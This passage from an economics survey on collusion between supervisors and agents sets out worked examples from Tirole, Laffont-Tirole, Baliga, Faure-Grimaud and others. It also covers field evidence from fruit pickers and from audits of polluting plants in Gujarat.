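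The agreement also fails if both agents know which contest is the last. Both will work in the last month whatever happened before, so neither can be punished then for working the month before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first month. The threat of dismissal failed in the same way for an outsider about to retire. This argument doesn't hold if the final contest has more than one equilibrium, because the agents can then reward or punish each other through the equilibrium they choose.

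Glover uses this exception to show how a company can benefit from repetition. Two managers work on a joint project for two years. Each year it succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.4 if one does and 0.3 if neither does, and working costs 1. In the second year, the company pays each manager 2.5 for a success. Both working is then an equilibrium worth 1 to each of them, and both shirking is an equilibrium worth 0.75. In the first year, the company pays only 2 for a success. A manager who shirks while the other works gains 0.2 that year, but if her colleague responds by shirking in the second year, she loses 0.25. She therefore works in both years, and the company saves on the first year's bonus.

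The threat may not be credible, because carrying it out would also lower the colleague's payoff by 0.25. If the two managers could agree on the better equilibrium at the start, they might agree on it again after a breach. Glover answers that people may well behave differently towards someone who has betrayed them.

He also applies this kind of monitoring to the two divisions whose success sometimes depends on the market alone. If one year in ten is good, paying the managers for joint success costs 15.59 per manager over two years, while paying them by comparison costs 18. If three years in ten are good, joint pay costs 20.82 and comparison still costs 18. Common luck therefore favours comparison, as it did in Holmström and Milgrom's model, although here nothing enforces the managers' promises.

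When the relationship has no fixed end, agents may also collude by taking turns. If one person's effort can replace another's, two students may alternate, each doing every other group assignment alone. Glover suggests that the professor require a presentation as well as a paper, so that the project needs everyone's effort.

Some evidence suggests that real managers rely on this kind of informal enforcement. Glover reports a study by Li, who used several models to estimate executives' risk aversion from their pay and checked how consistent the estimates were. A model in which executives monitor each other without enforceable contracts performed best, and one with enforceable side contracts did worse than a model in which each executive acts alone.

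### Removing an equilibrium the principal does not want

In Glover's opening example, the company had to double the bonus from 10 to 20 to remove the equilibrium in which both managers shirked. Glover describes a cheaper remedy that he developed with Arya. The company asks each manager to forecast her own division's result and adds a tiny payment for a correct forecast, chosen so that she forecasts success if she has worked and failure if she has shirked. A manager who forecasts failure in effect admits that she shirked. Her forecast doesn't reduce her own pay, but it raises the other manager's bonus to slightly more than 20.

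Suppose both managers plan to shirk. Each expects the other to forecast failure, and therefore expects the higher bonus. This makes working the better choice, so the plan fails. When both work and forecast success, the company pays only slightly more than the original bonus. The scheme only requires the managers to avoid plainly inferior choices and expect each other to do the same. But Glover admits that it is unclear how to adapt the scheme to managers who deal with each other repeatedly.

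A company can also create a bad equilibrium by rescuing both divisions whenever both are about to fail. In another of Glover's examples, a manager succeeds with probability 0.8 if she works and 0.6 if she shirks, and the company pays her a bonus of 6.25 if her division succeeds. Each manager nets 4.25 if both work and 4.75 if both shirk, because shirking together makes a rescue more likely. Both outcomes are equilibria. Here, comparing the divisions' results prevents collusion, because a manager who earns a bonus only when the other division fails gains nothing from a rescue.

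### Fruit pickers paid by comparison

*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) uses personnel records from a British fruit farm to test how workers respond to comparison. For the first part of the season, the farm based each picker's pay on her output relative to the group average. It then switched to piece rates, a fixed amount per kilogram. The paper compares productivity under the two schemes.

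Under relative pay, a picker who speeds up raises the average and so lowers everyone else's pay. If everyone picks half as much, nobody's pay changes and the work is easier. Under piece rates, one picker's speed doesn't affect what the others earn. The average worker's productivity was at least 50 per cent higher under piece rates. The researchers concluded that pickers on relative pay had partly taken into account the harm their effort did to others, holding back more than purely selfish workers would have but less than a group that colluded fully.

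The pickers held back more when they worked alongside close friends, as Bandiera and colleagues reported in the 2004 version of the study. They may have done so because they cared about their friends' pay, or because they feared what would happen if they worked harder. One of the farm's crops helps to separate these explanations, because it grew on tall, dense bushes that hid the pickers from their neighbours, and there they did not hold back. Someone who slows down purely out of kindness would do so even when hidden, so Bandiera and colleagues ruled out pure altruism as the motive. The pattern fits an understanding that the pickers enforced by watching each other, although it's impossible to tell from the records whether they ever discussed one.

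The finding about friends is weaker evidence of collusion on its own, because friendship can affect productivity even when workers have nothing to gain from coordinating. *Social Incentives in the Workplace* (2009) studied workers whose effort had no effect on each other's pay and found that a worker was more productive alongside friends who were more able than she was.

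## A supervisor who can hide evidence

The fruit pickers watched each other for their own purposes, and the farm learned nothing from it. A company can hire a supervisor to find out what its workers know, but like the ticket inspector, she may take a bribe to keep quiet. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* sets out the basic model of this problem.

### Four possible situations

In Tirole's model, profit is the sum of the agent's productivity and his effort, and the principal sees only the total. Suppose a chain of garages has a manager at each branch. One branch in three has strong local demand, and its weekly profit before the manager's pay is 400 euros plus his effort. The others have weak demand, and the weekly profit at each is 200 euros plus the manager's effort. An effort of *e* costs him *e*²/800, so the efficient effort is 400, which costs him 200. He learns the demand before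 he starts work, and quits if his pay won't cover the cost of his effort.

A supervisor visits each branch. Half the time she obtains a survey that proves how strong demand is, and otherwise she finds nothing. The manager knows which of these has happened. She can destroy a survey but can't forge one, so her evidence is what economists call hard information. If the chain could count on her honesty, it would pay her a flat wage and set these terms:

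| State | Demand | Supervisor has | Probability | Profit target | Manager's pay | His gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weak | proof | 1/3 | 600 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | weak | nothing | 1/3 | 500 | 112.5 | 0 |
| 3 | strong | nothing | 1/6 | 800 | 300 | 100 |
| 4 | strong | proof | 1/6 | 800 | 200 | 0 |

With proof, the chain asks for the efficient effort and pays the manager exactly what it costs him. Without proof, a manager with strong demand can pretend that it is weak. He then reaches the target of 500 with an effort of only 100, which costs him 12.5 and leaves him a gain of 100. To get him to admit that demand is strong, the chain must leave him at least that much. It limits this rent by setting the target at 500 instead of 600, where he could gain 150 by pretending.

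Tirole adds constraints requiring that, in each state, the supervisor and the manager together gain at least as much from the truth as from any false story they could agree on. The flat wage meets these constraints in three of the four states. In state 1 they could hide the proof of weak demand, but the manager would gain nothing whether they hid it or not. In state 2 a manager with weak demand would lose money by claiming that it was strong. In state 3 the manager gets 100 whether he admits to strong demand or not.

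The test fails in state 4, where hiding the survey raises the manager's gain from 0 to 100. If *Sᵢ* is the supervisor's pay in state *i* and *uᵢ* is the manager's gain, the chain must ensure that

*S*₄ + *u*₄ ≥ *S*₃ + *u*₃.

This constraint binds, so the chain must pay the supervisor more for proof of strong demand than for finding nothing. She can't earn the extra pay by reporting strong demand where there is none, because she would need a survey to prove it.

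### What disclosure costs

In Tirole's original model, the supervisor receives the whole of any bribe. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) adds a transfer cost, *λ*. The principal in this paper is the US Congress, which relies on an agency for information about a regulated firm. The transfer cost is measured per dollar received, so a benefit worth $1 to the supervisor costs the briber 1 + *λ* dollars. If *λ* is 0.25, the supervisor gets 80 cents of every dollar the briber spends, or *k* = 0.8 in Cont's notation.

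If the chain pays her a reward *R* for proof of strong demand, the manager must spend (1 + *λ*)*R* to make up for its loss. As with the ticket inspector, the chain can prevent the deal by making that at least as large as his stake, so that

*R* ≥ stake / (1 + *λ*).

With a stake of 100 and a transfer cost of 0.25, the reward is 80. The chain pays the supervisor 80 instead of leaving the manager 100, so her evidence saves it 20. If the transfer cost is zero, the reward is 100 and the chain saves nothing. Proof of weak demand is still useful in that case because it lets the chain ask for the efficient effort, and nobody at the branch gains by hiding the proof.

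A supervisor who doesn't mind risk can cost the chain even less. She earns the 80 at one branch in six, or 13.33 per branch on average. If she signs her contract before she visits any branches, the chain can cut her basic pay by 13.33 per branch without leaving her worse off on average. The cut is impossible if limited liability protects her basic pay, and expensive if she dislikes risk, as Tirole's supervisor does. *Risk averse supervisors and the efficiency of collusion* reports his finding that deterring collusion costs nothing if the supervisor is indifferent to risk and is impossible if she is infinitely averse to it. Between these extremes, the chain must pay her a premium for accepting an uncertain income. For small stakes, the premium grows with the square of the stake, so halving the stake cuts the premium to a quarter.

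### Why the principal can plan for honesty

Under Tirole's equivalence principle, the chain can't do better by saving the reward and letting the pair collude. Any side contract leads to some final division of money in each state, and the principal can write a contract that pays those amounts directly. The colluders then have nothing left to arrange. The principal therefore needs to consider only collusion-proof contracts when looking for the best one.

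If bribes lose value in transfer, the principal gains by paying the supervisor directly instead. *Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1996) proves this for a similar model. In the garage example, a chain that tolerates collusion pays the manager an extra 100 in state 4, which he can use to give the supervisor favours worth at most 80. If the chain pays her the 80 itself and the manager nothing extra, she is at least as well off, and the chain keeps the 20 that would have been lost in the transfer.

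A company may therefore pay a great deal to prevent collusion even if nobody in it ever takes a bribe. Laffont and Tirole compare visible attempts at capture to the tip of an iceberg, with the rest made up of rules and policies that exist only to prevent capture. Counting detected bribes would therefore understate the cost of collusion. The cost of the preventive rules would also be hard to measure, since many of them could have other purposes.

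### Reducing what there is to hide

The chain can also reduce the reward by reducing what a manager could gain from pretending that demand was weak. Suppose it lowers the target for weak demand without proof from 500 to 420 and pays the manager 60.5, just enough to compensate him for an effort of 220. A manager with strong demand could now gain only 60 from the pretence, so the reward for exposing him falls from 80 to 48.

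Branches that really do have weak demand now produce less. The chain loses 28 at each of them where the supervisor finds nothing, or 9.33 per branch on average. But it saves 40 in rent in state 3 and 32 in reward in state 4, which comes to 12 per branch. It therefore gains 2.67 overall. The best target depends on the transfer cost:

| Transfer cost | Target for weak demand without proof | Stake | Reward |
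|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion impossible | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 450 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 0.25 | 420 | 60 | 48 |
| 0 | 400 | 50 | 50 |

Laffont and Tirole prove in general that when the firm can bribe the agency, Congress gives an inefficient firm weaker incentives to cut its costs than it otherwise would, unless the agency has proof of the firm's type. The only change for an efficient firm is its rent. The weaker the incentives, the less an efficient firm gains by posing as an inefficient one. At the extreme, a contract that reimburses all costs removes that gain entirely, but it also gives the firm no reason to save money.

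The firm's ability to bribe can therefore hurt the firm. In the garage example, a manager with strong demand and no survey against him gains 100 if collusion is impossible but only 60 if the transfer cost is 0.25. He would be better off if he could prove that he would never offer a bribe.

### When a second group wants secrecy

In the garage example, nobody objects if the supervisor reveals that demand is weak. Laffont and Tirole consider a case where someone does object. In their model, proof that the firm is inefficient lets Congress give the firm stronger incentives, which lower its marginal cost and raise its output. If production causes pollution, local environmentalists want the agency to hide this proof. Congress must then pay the agency for both kinds of evidence.

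Congress can reduce the environmentalists' stake in the agency's report by raising output when there is no proof, so that output depends less on what the agency reports. Higher output makes cutting costs more important, so Congress also strengthens the inefficient firm's incentives. An efficient firm then has more to gain from posing as inefficient. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the efficient firm's rent rises with the environmentalists' power. The firm and the environmentalists both gain when Congress is badly informed, even though they disagree about pollution.

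Consumers who want low prices have no such influence in the model, even if they are well organised. Hiding evidence never lowers the price, so they have no reason to bribe the agency. These results assume that Congress needs the firm's product. If Congress can close down an inefficient firm, stronger environmentalists may well hurt the firm.

### Paying in favours

The inequality shows that the reward depends on how easily the agent can do the supervisor a favour. Tirole drew on sociologists' studies of factories and offices, in which people mostly repaid favours with favours. *Non Monetary Collusion* (Leppamaki, 2025) develops a theory of such exchanges.

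Laffont and Tirole describe similar practices in regulation. Officials hope for jobs in the industry they regulate and are kind to people they know personally. A firm can make an agency's life easier by not criticising it in public, or contribute to the campaign of a politician who has influence over it. A US Defense Department directive even allowed gratuities that were part of a "customary exchange of social amenities" between friends or relatives.

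A future job is a particularly convenient bribe because a supervisor can anticipate it without anyone promising it. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defence, who wrote that an officer who controls contractors too strictly may damage his chances of a second career with them after he retires.

The transfer cost of such favours includes the official's unease about accepting them and the risk of prosecution. If the bribe comes from a large group, such as consumers, it also includes the expense of organising the members. Laws can raise the transfer cost, and Laffont and Tirole show that in their basic model a higher cost for the firm always benefits Congress. But these laws also have drawbacks. A ban on moving from government to industry, for example, keeps managers out of jobs where their expertise is scarce.

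### Sending an outside auditor

Heavier punishments do not necessarily solve the problem, because a manager who faces a fine on top of losing his rent will pay more to keep the supervisor quiet. At a transfer cost of 0.25, each extra euro of fine can add 80 cents to the reward she needs. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study this effect in a company whose shareholders use an imperfect audit to check on a manager. They find that the shareholders should stop short of maximum deterrence, even if punishments have no upper limit and audits are free. The auditor is useful only if she has good information and the manager can be made to pay a lot.

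*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* also distinguishes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external ones, who are expensive but don't collude. The best contract may send in an external auditor at random. In the garage example, suppose an external auditor always discovers a survey that the supervisor has hidden, and the manager then loses his gain of 100 and pays a fine of 100. The chain sends the external auditor to half of the branches where the supervisor reports finding nothing.

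A manager who bribes the supervisor then has an even chance of gaining or losing 100, so he gains nothing on average and the chain doesn't need to reward her. Honest supervisors find nothing at half of all branches, and the outsider checks half of those, or a quarter of the total. The reward of 80 would have cost an average of 13.33 per branch, so random audits are cheaper if each visit costs less than 53.33. They work only if the manager can pay the fine and the outsider really is independent.

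The chain must also keep its promise to send the auditor. Once the threat has made everyone honest, the auditor would find nothing, so the chain would rather save her fee. If the manager expects this, the threat no longer deters him. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study auditing without such a commitment. They find that an auditor may be completely useless if people can easily compromise her independence, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud don't make her worth using. This gives companies a reason to want independent external auditors.

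### Evidence about effort

Collusion may cost the principal nothing if the supervisor reports on what an agent does rather than how productive he is. Suppose a museum wants a night guard to make his rounds, which costs him 60 euros a night in effort. On half the nights, a supervisor has a video that shows whether he walked or slept. The museum pays him 120 euros if she produces a video of him walking and nothing otherwise.

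If the guard walks, he earns 60 on average, which covers his effort. If he sleeps, he earns nothing whether or not the supervisor hands over the video, so he has no reason to bribe her to destroy it. The museum pays no more than it would with an honest supervisor, as long as the guard doesn't mind the risk. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, proves a general result of this kind. If the supervisor monitors effort and can hide evidence but not forge it, collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs, whatever kind of penalty the agent faces.

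The supervisor could threaten to destroy a video of the guard walking unless he pays her. Paying her a small bonus for each such video makes this threat hard to believe, because she would lose the bonus by carrying it out. Laffont and Tirole propose the same solution for an agency that might extort money from consumers. They add that the solution fails if a supervisor can build a reputation for toughness, as she might if she oversees many people.

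The same method would not work at the garages. The guard must decide whether to walk before he knows if there will be a video, but the manager already knows whether the supervisor has a survey. If demand is weak and there is no survey, he will work only if the chain pays him anyway. A manager with strong demand can then claim the same pay once the supervisor has destroyed the proof against him.

In *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (2000), Kessler concludes that a principal does strictly better by monitoring actions than by testing for an unknown ability. If monitoring is precise enough, the principal can do as well as if it saw everything itself, even when punishments are limited. This holds whether the supervisor is honest or colludes, but collusion hurts the principal if the supervisor can falsify the evidence.

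### Paying her not to look

The manager may also approach the supervisor before she has found anything. Suppose a visit costs her 10 in effort. A manager who knows that demand is strong expects to lose his 100 half the time if she visits, so he will pay up to 50 to keep her away. A bribe of 50 is worth 40 to her, while a visit gives her an even chance of earning 80, or 30 on average after the cost of her effort, so she takes the bribe and stays at home.

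A reward of 80 is therefore enough to make her hand over a survey she already has, but not enough to make her look for one. The chain must raise the reward to 100, which eliminates its saving of 20. The increase equals the cost of a visit divided by the chance that the visit produces a survey, so it is small if visits are cheap and usually successful. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to this kind of collusion and show that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost.

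This kind of deal also leaves less evidence, because there is no survey to destroy and nothing hidden for an outside auditor to find. The auditor would instead need to check whether the visit took place.

### When it is better to tolerate collusion

The equivalence principle assumes that the principal can write a contract for every situation and knows what kind of supervisor it has. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, drop the second assumption. In their model, some auditors are honest and would report the truth without a reward, but the principal can't tell which, so it must reward all of them to deter the dishonest ones from colluding.

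Suppose the chain has the original stake of 100 and reward of 80. If it pays no reward, it loses 100 when a dishonest supervisor hides a survey and nothing when an honest one reports it. Tolerating collusion is therefore better for the chain than paying the reward if more than a fifth of its supervisors are honest. According to Strausz, Tirole (1992) makes a similar argument in *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* about supervisors who differ in how scrupulous they are.

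Laffont and Tirole mention another exception. Congress pays the agency out of taxes, which distort the economy at a cost of roughly 30 cents per dollar raised in the United States. If an interest group could pay the agency at a lower cost than that, it might be better to let bribes make up part of the agency's income. They consider this unlikely in developed economies.

Strausz himself finds that a principal may have reason to tolerate collusion because he is tempted to change the contract later. Suppose a landlord wants a repair worth 300 to him. It costs the builder either 100 or 200, with equal probability, and only the builder and a supervisor know which. The supervisor can misreport the cost only with the builder's help, and she receives 80 per cent of the value of any bribe. After she reports, the landlord gets a warning of bribery in nine cases out of ten if there was a bribe, and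 in one case out of ten if there wasn't.

| Landlord's policy | His average gain |
|---|---|
| Offer 100 whatever the report | 100 |
| Believe the report, and reward the supervisor with 80 if the cost is low | 110 |
| Believe a report of high cost only if the alarm is silent, and reward the supervisor with 8 if the cost is low | 141 |
| Pay the supervisor nothing, let the two collude, and rely on the alarm | 140 |

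The third policy is the best if the landlord can keep to it. A builder with low costs who bribes the supervisor has only one chance in ten of being paid 200, so his stake falls to 10 and a reward of 8 is enough. But suppose she reports a high cost and the alarm goes off. The landlord knows the policy has made her honest, so the alarm must be false. If he keeps his offer at 100, the builder refuses and the landlord loses a repair on which he could have made 100, so he raises the offer to 200. Once the builder and supervisor expect this, the alarm no longer reduces the stake, and the landlord again has to reward her with 80 and gains 110.

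If he lets them collude instead, she always reports a high cost, so he learns nothing from her report. But the alarm now means a 90 per cent chance that the cost is low. Offering 100 is then the landlord's best choice, so he isn't tempted to raise it. He gains 140 on average, which makes tolerating bribery much better than preventing it.

This depends on how reliable the alarm is. If it detected only six bribes in ten and went off in four honest cases in ten, the landlord would gain 110 by tolerating collusion, the same amount he gets by paying the supervisor to be honest.

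## A supervisor who can invent a report

The supervisor at the garages could destroy a survey but not forge one. Many supervisors have no such evidence, only their word. If the ticket inspector says that a passenger boarded at the first station, the company can't tell whether she saw it. Economists call her report soft information because she can claim anything, regardless of what she knows.

The company had planned to pay her 10 euros for each such report, which is worth more to her than the passenger's dinners. If it takes her word, she can collect 10 euros for every passenger on the train. She can also commit extortion, which means demanding money in return for not making a false report. A passenger who boarded at the last stop owes 10 euros, but she can threaten him with a false report that would make the company charge him 30. He would pay up to 20 euros to prevent that. Her threat is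 believable because she would earn 10 euros by carrying it out.

Tirole thought that soft information would be useless to a principal whose supervisor and agent collude. Baliga's *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (1999) shows that it can be just as useful as hard evidence. Baliga was responding to Melville Dalton's 1959 study of a factory whose managers understated some costs and padded others with fictitious employees. The factory's chemists regularly tested a solution in its vats and reported that it met the laboratory's ideal, although it was about three times too strong.

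### Asking both of them

Baliga's principal asks the agent what the supervisor knows and compares the two answers. Suppose a council wants a repair worth 400 euros to it. The repair costs the builder either 100 or 200, with equal probability. If the cost is low, the supervisor finds this out half the time. Otherwise she learns nothing. The builder knows what she has learned, and she receives 80 per cent of the value of any bribe. Without her, the council would do best to offer 200. With her, it asks both of them for a report and pays as follows once the builder has done the repair:

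| Reports | Builder | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Both say she found a low cost | 100 | 80 |
| Both say she found nothing | 200 | 0 |
| The reports differ | 0 | 0 |

As at the garages, a reward of 80 is enough to stop the builder from bribing the supervisor to hide a low cost. If she has found nothing, she can't invent a low cost alone, because the builder would contradict her. To get a low-cost builder to back her invented report, she would have to make up his loss of 100, and she would have only 80 to offer. The council pays 195 on average, the same as if her information were hard. To avoid paying either of them, the council might be tempted to bribe one to contradict the other. Baliga prevents this by making the council forfeit a large sum whenever the reports differ.

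The scheme is weaker against threats than against bribes. Suppose the supervisor has found nothing, the builder's cost is low, and she announces that she will report a low cost anyway. He gets nothing if he contradicts her and 100 if he agrees, which only covers his cost. He is no worse off agreeing, and if he does, she collects 80. This is also an equilibrium, and the builder would pay up to 100 to avoid it. Baliga proves that no bribe can upset the truthful equilibrium, but not that the two will play it.

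The supervisor in this example sometimes learns nothing, but she is never wrong. Cont finds that mistakes make soft information less valuable than hard evidence when the agent also chooses how much effort to exert. If the supervisor can be wrong, she and a productive agent can claim that her signal showed low productivity, and the principal can't dismiss the claim as impossible. In Cont's model, she is worth hiring only if her signal, when she gets one, is correct with probability above 1/(2 − *k*), where *k* is the share of a bribe that reaches her. If she receives half of a bribe, she must be right more than 67 per cent of the time. If she receives 80 per cent, the threshold is 83 per cent, and if she receives all of it, she is never worth hiring.

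The economist Chiou finds that a supervisor's concern for her career may also make collusion worse. When it does, the principal does best to hide part of the supervisor's record from future employers.

### A supervisor who bets on her own report

Baliga's scheme works only because bribes lose value in transfer, and he takes the size of that loss as given. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) assumes that bribes lose no value. In its model, collusion is costly because the supervisor doesn't know everything about the agent.

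Suppose a shop orders chairs from a workshop. A chair costs the workshop either 20 or 30 euros to make, with equal probability, and only the workshop knows which. Each extra chair is worth less to the shop, falling to about 50 euros after 50 chairs and 20 euros after 80. A supervisor visits and forms an impression of the cost that is right two times in three. The workshop knows her impression, but the shop doesn't.

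If the supervisor were honest, the shop would order 80 chairs from a workshop that admits to low costs. If the workshop claimed high costs, the shop would order 65 chairs when her impression agreed and 50 when it didn't. A low-cost workshop could make 10 euros per chair by claiming high costs, so the shop must pay it a rent of 650 or 500 euros, depending on the size of that order, to admit its low costs. The shop orders fewer chairs when her impression contradicts the claim because this lowers the rent.

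A low-cost workshop therefore gains 150 euros if a supervisor who thinks costs look low reports that they look high. The shop can prevent this deal by making her bet on her impression. If she reports that costs look low, she receives 150 euros when the workshop reports low costs and pays 300 when it reports high costs. Since an impression of low costs is right two times in three, the bet is worth zero on average if she and the workshop both tell the truth.

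She could avoid the 300 fine by agreeing with the workshop to report a high impression if its costs turn out to be high. But she must offer the side contract before she knows the workshop's costs. Her promise would raise the order for a high-cost workshop from 50 to 65 chairs. This would make lying to her more attractive to a low-cost workshop, and she would have to leave it an extra 150 to keep it honest. The promise saves her 300 one time in three and costs her 150 two times in three, so on average she gains nothing.

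Collusion therefore costs the shop nothing if the supervisor is indifferent to risk and can pay the fine. The shop does as well as if it had formed the impression itself. If she dislikes risk, it must pay her extra for accepting the bet, so it makes the bet smaller by bringing the two order sizes closer together. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' formulas give these results for the chairs:

| | Indifferent to risk | Moderately averse | Extremely averse |
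|---|---|---|---|
| Order if costs are high but look low | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Order if costs are high and look high | 65 | 62.5 | 60 |
| Her reward if costs look low and are low | 150 | 75 | 0 |
| Her fine if costs look low but are high | 300 | 123 | 0 |

With extreme risk aversion, the shop ignores her impression and orders the same 60 chairs that it would order without her.

A better-informed supervisor isn't always more useful. If she knew the workshop's costs exactly, it could not lie to her, so nothing would limit their collusion. They would act as a single firm, and her reports would be useless. Her reports would also be useless if her impression of the costs were right only half the time. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that when the supervisor is risk-averse, the level of accuracy that is best for the principal lies between these extremes.

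### Letting the supervisor hire the agent

The shop could also deal only with the supervisor and let her hire the workshop. If she is indifferent to risk, the shop can offer her 2,250 euros for 80 chairs, 1,950 for 65 or 1,200 for 50, and require her to deliver one of these orders once she signs.

If costs look high to the supervisor, she offers the workshop a choice between 80 chairs for 2,250 and 65 for 1,950, and keeps nothing. If they look low, she offers it 80 chairs for 2,100 or 50 for 1,500. She then gains 150 if costs are low and loses 300 if they are high, as she did when the shop dealt with both her and the workshop. She is no worse off than if she had offered the larger orders, and a tiny change in the prices would make her prefer this choice. The shop gets the same chairs at the same total price.

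Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that this equivalence also holds when the supervisor is risk averse. Dealing with both parties can't be worse for the shop than delegation, because the shop could always write a contract with both that has the same results. The only other thing it gains is the ability to promise the workshop something if the workshop refuses the supervisor's side contract. Under delegation, a workshop that refuses gets nothing.

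The supervisor avoids colluding because it would increase the profit she must leave a low-cost workshop. If the shop already guarantees the workshop that much, she has nothing more to lose by colluding. The shop therefore wants to leave the workshop as little as possible while still getting the truth from it, and so does a supervisor who hires the workshop herself. Since the shop gains nothing from being able to promise the workshop a profit directly, delegation does equally well.

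Delegation even has an advantage. When the shop deals with both the supervisor and the workshop, the workshop's refusal of a side contract might change what the supervisor believes about its costs, and this can create other equilibria, including one with false reports. Under delegation, the workshop gains nothing by refusing, no matter what she believes. But the shop must be able to commit to not talking to the workshop. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also acknowledge that delegation does worse if side contracts are hard to enforce or if many supervisors are honest, because the shop then gives up protection it would otherwise have.

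### When delegation does worse

The equivalence depends on what the supervisor can learn. In the chair example, the cost has two possible levels, and the supervisor can get either impression at either level. *Mechanism Design with Collusive Supervision* (Celik, 2009) studies a supervisor whose information rules out some of the agent's possible costs and is never wrong. She might learn that a chair costs 20 or 30 euros, not 40. Under a standard condition on how likely the different costs are, delegating to her leaves the principal worse off than having no supervisor, while a suitable contract with both her and the agent leaves the principal better off. According to an earlier version of the paper (Celik, 2004), hiring the supervisor can lower total welfare even when the principal gains.

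The timing of collusion matters too. The chair supervisor accepts her bet before the workshop tells her its costs. If they could make a deal before she signed, she could agree to sign only if costs were low. She would then collect the 150 and never pay the 300. *Consulting collusive experts* (Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, 2020) allows this kind of deal, in which an expert and an agent who already know each other coordinate on whether to take part. It finds that delegating to the expert is never profitable, but consulting her while also contracting with the agent is usually worthwhile.

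In *Collusion and delegation under information control* (Asseyer, 2020), the principal chooses what the supervisor learns. In an example based on the paper's, a client values a job at 250 euros, and it costs a builder 100, 200 or 300, with equal probability. Without a supervisor, the client offers 100 and gains 50 on average. A supervisor who knew the exact cost would not help, because she and the builder would always ask for the highest price the client would pay.

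Suppose instead that she learns only whether the cost is 200. She chooses a price to offer the builder. If he accepts it, the client pays him that price and pays her 200 minus that price. If he refuses, she pays the client 100. When she knows that the cost is 200, she offers 200 and gets nothing. Otherwise, she offers 100. She then gains 100 if the cost is 100 and loses 100 if it is 300, which averages to zero. If she raised the price in return for a bribe, she would pay for the increase herself. The client gains 66.67 on average, which is the entire gain available from the job.

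A client can create this odd pattern of knowledge by withholding certain information from the supervisor. Suppose the job has two tasks, each either plumbing or wiring, and the builder specialises in one of these trades. The job costs 100, plus 100 for each task outside his trade. A supervisor who knows the tasks but not the builder's trade knows that a mixed job costs 200, and that any other job costs either 100 or 300. The client should therefore show her the plans and withhold the builder's past record.

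The arrangement works only if the supervisor can afford to lose 100. Asseyer proves that delegation is optimal if her budget is large or the job is worth little to the principal, but that contracting with both her and the builder is better if her budget is small and the job is valuable. Under delegation, the principal can make her pay only when the job doesn't go ahead, because she could block any job she would lose money on by demanding an impossibly large bribe from the builder. A valuable job nearly always goes ahead, so the principal rarely collects, and if her budget is small, the principal also collects little each time.

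### Choosing between bribery and extortion

A reward that stops a supervisor from taking bribes can encourage her to extort money. Suppose the museum no longer has video and must rely on the supervisor's word. The guard's rounds still cost him 60 euros in effort, and he receives 65 if she reports that he walked. She always knows whether he did. The museum checks some of her reports, so a false report costs her an average of 20 euros in fines.

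If the guard sleeps, he can offer the supervisor up to 65 to say that he walked, which is worth 52 to her. The fine alone isn't enough to stop her from accepting, so the museum must also pay her at least 32 for reporting that he slept. But at that reward she gains 12 by reporting an honest guard as asleep, even after the expected fine. She can therefore demand up to 65 from a guard who has walked, and a guard who foresees this has no reason to walk.

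With a reward of 20 or less, the supervisor gains nothing by accusing an honest guard, but she would still take a bribe from one who slept. If she can set the bribe, she charges him the full 65. He then ends up with nothing if he sleeps and 5 if he walks, so he walks and there is no bribery. The museum does better by leaving bribery possible than by making extortion profitable, because a bribe punishes the guard for sleeping and extortion punishes him for walking. *Bribery versus extortion: allowing the lesser of two evils* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2010) takes its name from this choice.

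Bribery is more of a problem if the guard can bargain. If the supervisor's reward for a bad report is 20, she would accept a bribe that costs him only 50, so he would still gain 15 by sleeping. The museum would then have to check her more often or fine her more heavily. Both measures discourage false accusations as well as false praise, whereas a larger reward for bad reports discourages only false praise.

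But extortion isn't always bad for the principal. Suppose the principal has promised a productive agent a large rent if the supervisor makes a certain report. Cont points out in a footnote that the supervisor could take most of this rent by threatening to withhold the report. The principal can instead cut the agent's rent and pay the supervisor to make the report. This costs less than the original rent because bribes lose value in transfer.

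### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A field experiment in India tested independent pay combined with re-checks. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. Rules limited how many plants an audit team could take on and how many years in a row a firm could audit the same plant, and the regulator could ban auditors who lied. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) nevertheless found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. At most plants, the required measurements alone would have cost more than that, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

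The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system and changed the rules for the others:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could no longer look for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically within about ten days.
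- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The bonus rewarded accuracy and not bad news, so it gave auditors no reason to invent violations.

Re-checks at plants under the old system showed that auditors' reports were unreliable. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93 per cent of the plants met the legal limit, and put 73 per cent of them just below it, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent of the plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent.

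Audit firms that worked under both systems reported fewer plants within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. But some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39 per cent of the smoke readings just below the limit, where the re-checks found only 14 per cent.

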